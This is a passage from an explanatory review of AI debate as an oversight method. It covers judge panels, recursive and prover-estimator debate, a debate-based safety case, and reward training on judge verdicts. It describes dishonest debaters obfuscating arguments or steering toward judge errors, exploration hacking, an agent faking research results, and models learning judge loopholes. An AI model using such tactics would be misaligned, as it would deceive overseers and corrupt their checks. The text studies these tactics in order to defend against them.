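Acting only on confident verdicts improves accuracy but leaves many questions undecided. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. The others must have been about 56% accurate. A developer could use confidence to decide which cases to send to an expert, although a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

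Confidence is useful in this way only if the process behind it doesn't inflate it. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, and were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence. The cut-off should therefore be set using a labelled sample with the same kind of debate and judge. Experts should check some of the confident verdicts too, because a persuasive falsehood can leave a judge very sure of the wrong answer.

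## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Taking a vote among several judges can guard against a single judge who falls for a confident falsehood. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but when most of the judges make the same mistake, the verdict is still wrong and looks more certain.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the voters. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

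Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, list three conditions for a larger group to do better: voters must be more likely than chance to be right, vote for what they believe, and decide independently of one another.

Judges who do better than chance on average may still do worse than chance on some questions. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on 70 questions out of 100, but only 25% of the time on the other 30, where a common misconception points to the wrong answer. Their average accuracy is 60%.

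| Number of judges | 60% accurate on every question | 40% accurate on every question | Mixed questions, overall | The 30 misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 63.8% | 15.6% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 67.2% | 7.1% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

On the mixed questions, overall accuracy rises with every judge added, but the panel becomes more likely to get the 30 misleading questions wrong. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would miss this.

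Correlated errors also reduce how much each extra judge contributes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that above two. The formula comes from an upper limit on the error rate of a vote, so it is only a rough guide.

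### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question. Between estimates, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on two more, and nothing on the other two. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreeing with the group.

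Seeing the others' estimates made the students' answers much more alike but did not significantly reduce the error of the group as a whole. The students' confidence also rose more than it did on questions where they saw no one else's estimates.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how individuals can improve while the group does not:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

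All three terms are squared distances, and diversity is the spread of the estimates around their average. Suppose two people guess 80 and 140 when the right number is 100. If they see each other's guesses and move to 105 and 115, the average individual error falls from 1,000 to 125, but their average guess is still 110, no closer to the right number. The right number now also lies outside the range of their guesses, which would mislead anyone who used that range as a guide. In the experiment, the right answer likewise ended up nearer the edge of the group's range.

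The method of combining answers also matters. The correct number of murders was 198. A few enormous guesses raised the mean of the students' first estimates to 838, but the geometric mean, which gives large guesses less weight, was 174.

### Discussing the question

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people talk to each other and got a much better result. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

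The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. When people answered the four questions that nobody had discussed a second time, error fell by less than 3%.

Discussion made the answers within a group more alike, as seeing other people's estimates had in Zurich, but it also moved the groups further apart, so averaging across groups could still cancel errors. When Navajas and colleagues averaged the revised answers of people who had each been in a different group, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of answers from whole groups. This favours several small, separate discussions over one large one.

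The participants seem to have exchanged reasons as well as numbers. The groups' answers were more accurate than those that seven simple rules would have produced, including taking the median and following the most confident member. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest of six descriptions of how they had reached agreement, although people may not know what swayed them.

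The starting opinions also matter. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models the kind of experiment that Lorenz and colleagues ran, concludes that whether social influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a similar conclusion after reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people.

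### Yes-or-no questions and the initial majority

Judges of AI debates usually choose between two answers instead of estimating a number. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2022), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that on such questions social influence tends to enlarge the initial majority, whether or not it is right. If most members of a group start out wrong, even more of them tend to end up wrong, and their growing agreement makes the group look more trustworthy.

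They also found that a vote can become less accurate while the group's numerical estimates improve. Suppose three people must decide whether a number is above 100, and the number is 105. Their estimates are 40, 101 and 102, so two of the three vote correctly. After comparing estimates, they move to 85, 97 and 98. Their average rises from 81 to about 93, closer to 105, but all three now vote wrongly.

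Following the most confident person does not help when most people are wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and took the answer of whichever one was more confident. This worked better than relying on the more accurate member of the pair when most people were right about a question, but worse when most were wrong. Koriat argues that confidence reflects how widely other people share an answer, which is a good sign of truth only when the common answer is correct.

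Arguments can overturn a wrong majority if the right answer can be demonstrated. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their answers to reasoning problems. Many switched to the right answer and very few switched to a wrong one, although nothing in the arguments indicated how confident their author was.

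Mercier and Claidière describe a 2017 experiment in which students sitting in a grid worked alone on a logical or mathematical problem for five minutes. For the next 15 minutes, students in some groups could discuss it with their neighbours, while those in others could only look at their neighbours' answers. Performance improved faster with discussion. Most members had the right answer in only 3 of the 12 discussion groups before discussion, and in all 12 afterwards.

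Mercier and Claidière then repeated the test with 1,958 visitors to a science festival, in 33 larger and more varied groups. In one problem, a baguette and a candy cost €1.10 together, the baguette costs €1 more than the candy, and participants had to find the price of the candy. Many people answer 10 cents, but anyone can check that this would make the total €1.20. Discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's answer on problems like this. On factual questions, such as the number of goals at the 2010 World Cup, discussion improved individual answers and either improved the group's average or left it unchanged.

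These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they used different questions and let people exchange different things.

| Type of question | What people exchange | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a number | Estimates only | Answers converge, but the average may not improve |
| Estimating a number | Reasons, in small separate groups | The average across groups improves |
| Yes or no, hard to demonstrate | Votes or estimates | The initial majority grows, right or wrong |
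| Any question with a demonstrable answer | Arguments | A correct minority can win |

An AI debate can fall into either of the last two rows. If one judge has found an input that makes a program fail, the others can confirm the failure by running the program. But if the dispute is about which expert report to trust, a judge who is right may have no decisive evidence to show the others.

### Panels of people after a debate

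Carro and colleagues, who compared debate with consultancy using single judges, also combined the verdicts of several people. After the judges had voted, the researchers sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The judges did not know when they voted that their answers would be combined.

| Rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
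| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant. The weighted vote did slightly better, but the 2.8-point difference amounts to only two of the 72 groups, so it is weak evidence for weighting.

The gain of 19.4 points also exaggerates what voting contributed. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 48% of individuals were right before the debate and 59% after it. Majority voting lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time, so it widened the gap between the two results. If 59% of judges are right and their errors are independent, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time, close to what the groups achieved. Voting therefore added roughly 4 points to the accuracy of a single judge who had read the debate.

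A panel's accuracy still depended heavily on its members' starting beliefs. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86.1% of panels where most members had begun with the correct general belief about the topic, but in only 44.4% of panels where most had begun with the wrong one.

In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it in small online rooms for 3 to 10 minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Their confidence also rose, but their accuracy did not change significantly (54.3% before and 57.1% after).

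Discussion added nothing, perhaps because the participants had little new evidence to give each other. They were judging unfamiliar facts about science and technology, had agreed not to look anything up, and had all just read the best arguments that two AI debaters could offer. Discussion might do more for judges who can run code or consult sources and report what they find.

### Panels of AI judges

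Carro and colleagues built most of their AI panels from copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some copies the correct general belief and others the wrong one, so that a panel of three always split two to one and a panel of seven split four to three. In half the panels, the majority had the correct belief. After reading the debate, the panels either voted or discussed it for three rounds.

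| Panels of three copies | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Discussion, agreement optional | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The only significant change was the drop in accuracy when the judges had to agree. It came from panels in which most judges held the correct belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority also switched sides more often when the panel had to agree (53.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% when it did not).

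The scoring may account for much of that 4.9-point drop. Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total. The result is a good reason not to require agreement, since a panel that cannot agree gives no usable verdict, but it is weaker evidence that the judges persuaded each other to abandon correct answers.

The planted beliefs also largely determined the votes. Panels of three using simple majority voting were right 95.5% of the time when most members had been given the correct belief and 12.1% when most had been given the wrong one. Average accuracy had to be near 50% unless the debate changed many judges' minds. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference, but the same design gave the extra judges little chance to help. The experiment is better at testing how a panel handles a shared mistake than at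 measuring how accurate AI panels normally are.

The researchers also tried varied panels, drawing the members at random from five models. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In varied panels of three, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.1%, but this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

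The members of the varied panels ran on different models, and each also had an invented identity, with a religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these two differences helped. Some of the models were also more accurate than others, so the gain may have come from stronger members persuading weaker ones. In the panels of seven, half the gain only recovered accuracy lost when the members read the debate, which had lowered it from 61.3% to 58.3%. The researchers did not test voting in varied panels after the debate, so it is unknown whether a simple vote among different models would have done as well as the discussion.

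The AI judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. After debate, they were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their planted belief than in answers that did not, so judges with a false belief were less confident when they were right. Weighting these judges' votes by confidence would favour the wrong answer, as Koriat's results would predict.

None of these panels faced a debater that was trying to exploit them. The debaters had fixed positions and did not know what the judges believed. Theoretical work suggests that varied juries could make judge hacking harder, but testing this would require training debaters against the panel.

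### Juries that share mistakes

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found that a jury can add little when its members fail on the same items. They tested 16 small language models on judging whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. Each configuration made 64,824 judgments. They then formed all ten possible three-member juries from the five best judges.

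The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury 89.61%. If the three members of that jury had made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. The jury gained so little because its members tended to be wrong on the same cases. It also cost about three times as much to run.

Laddha and colleagues then let three judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. This is often called multi-agent debate, though the judges share a goal and none wins by exposing a mistake. No group did as well after discussion as its strongest member did alone. The best group, three copies of one model, scored 87.0%, against 87.8% for that model alone. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member, so mixing models does not guarantee improvement. Laddha and colleagues suggest that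 a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, and that a confident wrong verdict can spread.

These judges could see the reference answer, which real supervisors of advanced AI would not have, so they mostly had to decide whether two answers matched. Without a reference answer, judges might disagree more, in which case a vote could correct more individual mistakes, or they might share misconceptions about the subject.

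Discussion can work better if developers train models for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a model pairs of its own solutions to mathematics problems, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for working out the correct answer. Groups of models trained this way did better in discussion than groups trained only to solve problems alone. The training used problems whose answers a computer could check, so it's unclear how far the skill would extend to questions that nobody can check.

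The analysis also suggests why long discussions stop helping. Each round is another chance to catch an error, but each helps less than the last. Because the models all receive the same messages, their answers also become more correlated, which reduces the effective number of judges.

### Setting up a panel

Judges should record a verdict and a confidence rating before they learn what anyone else thinks. Once they have seen each other's answers, it is too late to collect independent verdicts. An auditor can also use the first verdicts to calculate the correction and reversal rates of any later discussion, and drop the discussion stage if it does not help.

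A simple majority of the judges' first verdicts is a sensible default. Weighting verdicts by confidence is worth trying if more confident judges are right more often on a labelled sample. The sample should include questions that most judges get wrong, because weighting makes the combined verdict less accurate on those questions.

The best way to choose varied judges is to compare their mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 questions out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four of the questions. If they are both wrong on 14, the correlation between their errors is about 0.63, and seven judges with that correlation would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Different model names or invented identities are a poor substitute for this comparison. If every available judge makes the same mistakes, the money is better spent on one stronger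 judge or on better evidence.

Discussion makes most sense when a judge may have found something the others can check, such as a failing test or a misquoted source. Dissenters should state what they found, and the other judges should check it before voting again. With a large panel, the designer can run separate discussions and combine their results, as Navajas and colleagues did.

Judges on a panel should be free to disagree, since a developer can use split votes to decide which cases to send to an expert. The developer can still accept an answer only when every judge has independently approved it, a rule that is stricter than majority voting and resembles bridging in Community Notes. Suppose three judges with independent errors each approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A majority vote would approve 90% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Requiring all three to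 approve would reduce those figures to 51% and 3%. Rejecting more right answers may be justified where a false endorsement does serious harm, provided that the judges reach their verdicts separately. If they have to keep talking until they agree, they may be unanimous only because the minority gave in.

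## Handling arguments too long for the judge to check

Adding judges does not help when an argument is too long for any of them to check. Length favours whoever makes the claim, because a false claim often takes less work to make than to refute. Anyone can write in ten seconds that a 300-page report contains no evidence for its conclusion, while a critic may need a day to find and explain that evidence. An AI system can write thousands of lines of code in minutes and claim that the code has no bugs.

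Recursive debate is meant to spare the judge from checking a long argument in full. The critic disputes one step of the argument, the other debater breaks that step into smaller ones, and the critic picks one of those to dispute. They continue until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to check.

### Finding one wrong entry in a long sum

Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £51,300. Every receipt is for £50, so the true total is £51,200, but Alice has entered receipt 700 as £150. The judge has time for only a few checks. In each round, Alice states a total for each half of the disputed receipts, the judge confirms that the two totals add up to her previous figure, and Bob picks the half whose total is wrong.

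| Round | Receipts in dispute | Alice's total, first half | Alice's total, second half | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | £25,600 | £25,700 | Second |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | £12,900 | £12,800 | First |
| 3 | 513–768 | £6,400 | £6,500 | Second |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 699–700 | £50 | £150 | Second |

The judge then looks at receipt 700 and sees that it is for £50. In total, the judge makes 11 checks (ten additions and one receipt) instead of checking all 1,024 receipts and 1,023 additions. With about a million receipts, the judge would need 21 checks.

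Alice cannot avoid being caught by switching to correct subtotals partway through, because two correct subtotals would not add up to her false total. If her original total were right, Bob would have no false half to pick, and every path would end at a correct entry. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a huge number, in which the judge only adds and subtracts, then tests a single number at the end.

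The procedure could also work outside arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who says that a function in a long program returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one line, then to a library the line uses, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program.

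But Bob saves much less work than the judge does. To pick the half with the error every time, Bob has to add up the receipts. If he guessed instead, his chance of reaching receipt 700 would be 1 in 1,024.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate of this kind, with polynomially many steps, in which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Time, memory, or the number of steps is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

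In symbols, the answer to question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here H is the judge. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts. A judge working alone could solve only problems in P, which have polynomial-time algorithms. A judge who checks evidence from a single adviser could solve problems in NP, where a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check.

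The theorem assumes that both debaters always find their best move, however much computation that takes. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under similar assumptions, a judge needs to read very few bits (binary digits) of the input and the debate. In the paper's protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob writes the address of one wrong step. The judge reads the address, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

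The paper also gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. That figure is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, but the number of bits the protocol needs rises slowly with the length of the computation. Even so, the requirement that Bob can find the wrong step is a bigger obstacle in theory than the judge's time. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

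### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people debated physics questions, such as one about icebergs, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers responded with stricter rules, including cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument came under dispute later. A debater who changes the meaning of a word to suit each dispute will then contradict the copy. (With human debaters, of course, the copy is only an approximation.)

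Those rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but is about as likely to be true as false if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend it with further claims chosen in the same way. Eventually they are either defending a true claim or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. By then, even they may not know where the argument fails.

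An honest opponent can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong, because they reached their own answer by another route. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. At least one of those claims is false. But an opponent who could always identify a false claim could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

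Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Judges had no such clue in the physics debates. The honest arguments in those debates were also long, with many places where a single error could have ruined them.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. The most they can say about any step is that it has a 99% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says 100%. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, and would need to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error. The judge would see almost exactly the same debate if all 100 steps were true and a dishonest critic claimed that one must be false but couldn't say which.

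Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish much less than the 2018 theorem suggests. A judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to be searched for errors or robust enough to survive a few. Expert intuition often fits neither form. Later protocols have tried to use both kinds of argument.

### Writing the argument out in full

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater must write out every step of the argument, which leaves no unexplored branch in which to hide an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. For example, human raters could help train a model that drafts contracts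 by reading a fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it is.

The protocol also covers judgments on which people disagree. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in one study. Bob can accept this estimate or stop the debate and challenge it. If he challenges it, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

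This method works only if small errors in such predictions cannot add up to a different conclusion. If the probability of every human answer changed by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer could change by at most some number K of points. The number of human judgments needed is proportional to K², so for an argument with a million steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000.

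A constant number of judgments can still be very large. When K is 1, the settings in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one challenge. Those settings were used in a mathematical proof and were probably not chosen to keep the number of samples low.

The greater limitation is that Alice must be able to write the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long for the AI system to produce, even when its own computation is short. Developers would then have to return to recursion, which allows obfuscated arguments.

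### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to give sensible probabilities. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability for each answer. The more probability Bob gives to Alice's answer, the larger Alice's initial reward.
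2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol picks one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would be true in that case. Alice gains if Bob's earlier estimate was off in the direction Alice predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
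5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

If Bob first gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, Alice can expect to gain 0.3 by saying that 90% was too high. (The protocol then multiplies this by a factor that grows in later rounds, so that exposing Bob late outweighs earlier losses.)

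Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. He gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and no chance that all ten are true. If Alice cannot find the factor either, she gains nothing on average by disputing these estimates. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the right range and would usually have lost.

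With this change, a dishonest Bob could cast a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being changed from its correct answer, the main conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Lower values of ρ are better.

An argument might be a chain of ten steps that must all be true. If each step has a 1% chance of being false and no two are ever false together, the conclusion fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. Another argument might rest on ten pieces of evidence and fail only if at least five of them are wrong. With the same 1% chance for each, its conclusion can fail at most 2% of the time, so ρ is 2.

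Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of five levels, a critic who picked at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 2, prover-estimator debate should give a useful training signal after on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates.

If Alice can find only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could exclude much careful reasoning, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

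The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computation may grow with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, which is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which developers would not have. They would have to train Bob and hope that he became good enough. A version of the paper dated July 2026 changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

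### Trying it with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both the prover and the estimator, using questions about the long stories in QuALITY. They began with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. Stronger models stood in for the human judge at the last level. The researchers updated the estimator every training round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round.

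Neither model learned its role. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behavior. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the final judgments were noisy, which made it harder for either model to learn.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, and not just from a lack of scale, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The models were far weaker than current ones, the debates were shallow, and the researchers did not measure obfuscation. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if capable models played the game well, but it does show that training can fail to produce good players even when the rules are good.

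A better test would hide known flaws in arguments of different lengths, add sound arguments of the same lengths, and measure how often the protocol rejects each kind.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Recursion makes the whole verdict depend on one small check. If a judge gets 5% of these checks wrong at random, about 5% of verdicts will be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which would reduce random errors.

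Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous than random ones, because a debater can steer towards them. Suppose the judge misreads handwritten sevens as ones, which affects 10 of the 1,024 receipts. A random check would reach one of those ten about 1% of the time. But if Alice's total is correct and Bob wants to discredit it, he can choose halves that lead to one of them every time. A jury that makes the same mistake would agree with him. A judge's average accuracy on small checks is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the verdicts will be against a skilled opponent. Auditors should let debaters search for checks that the judge gets wrong, then measure how often the debaters can win by using them.

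Theory has not settled whether debate can still work if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. The 2023 proof allows human answers to vary, but it leaves open the case of consistent error.

Even a judge who reasons perfectly can reach the wrong answer if they can't take in all the relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which each argument reveals one fact, or feature, about the world. The judge updates perfectly on every feature but can take in only a limited number. A debater scores higher the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief, relative to their opponent's answer. Kovařík and Carey proved that giving the true answer is the best strategy if the question depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without the other's help.

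With fewer rounds, debaters may do best by giving a wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, and the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off. In four rounds, the two debaters can reveal at most eight switches. The judge will still think the chance of an even number is 50%, so the best answer for both debaters is 50%, even though they know the truth.

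Recursion would solve this example by letting the debaters make claims about groups of switches. Alice could say that an odd number of the first five switches are on and that an odd number of the last five are on, and Bob could dispute one of those claims. They would then split the disputed group in the same way, and after at most four splits the judge would only have to look at one switch.

### What a safety case would still have to assume

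A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

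Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking.

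The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The candidate is prover-estimator debate, so the sketch has to assume that the arguments are stable, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of this blank. They must also assume that human judges make few systematic errors, and they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Some good research decisions may rest on a sense of what is promising that nobody can break down into checkable steps.

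A judge who sees only the end of one path may also miss a contradiction elsewhere. A debater could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each looks true but together they do not support the conclusion. Cross-examination can expose this, but it is not part of prover-estimator debate.

To support the third claim, the company keeps training the agent while using it. The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% are bad, the company should expect about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent could coordinate these to do as much harm as possible, so the setting is safe only if serious sabotage would take many more than ten. The sketch does not cover settings where a single action could cause a disaster.

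*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more broadly for focusing on justifying systems after developers have built them. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues do specify in their sketch how to train and isolate the agent, but conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind.

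## Training AI systems on the judge's verdicts

Debate may help a judge reach a good verdict on a single question but fail when a developer rewards a model thousands of times for winning. Suppose a judge catches 95% of a model's wrong answers. That is fairly good protection for someone who asks one question. But a model in training produces many answers, and each wrong one that the judge accepts earns a reward. If those answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or a skipped step, training makes that feature more frequent. The same judge may then catch a much smaller share of the errors, because the model now makes more of the kind the judge misses.

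In the 2026 image experiments, a consultant that searched harder found more ways to trick the judge within a single game. Training lets a model reuse such tricks in every later game.

### How a verdict changes the model

Training on a debate with one critique repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question as the proposer.
2. The same model, or another one, attacks the answer as the critic.
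3. The judge reads the question, the answer and the critique, and gives a verdict.
4. The verdict becomes a reward for each side.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes more speeches like the ones that earned high rewards.

The judge is usually frozen, which means that it doesn't learn from the debates.

In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares the rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets this weight in the update:

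weight = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each of those six gets about 0.5. An answer that fools the judge therefore changes the model most on hard questions, where the model's other attempts usually fail.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested which of a judge's errors a model exploits first. They chose 14 kinds of worthless answer that AI judges sometimes accept. Their small model almost never produced these by itself, so they taught it to produce each kind occasionally. Before reinforcement learning began, they multiplied how often the model gave each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it.

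The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all of them on hard questions. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest product. It was the one with the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's worst flaw may therefore do no harm if the model never happens to exploit it, while training can quickly teach the model to exploit a smaller flaw that suits the way it already writes.

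A developer could run this audit before training, but it predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the model later switched to another exploit that the judge accepted more often. In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of answer, and the model found a different exploit each time.

### What happens without a critic

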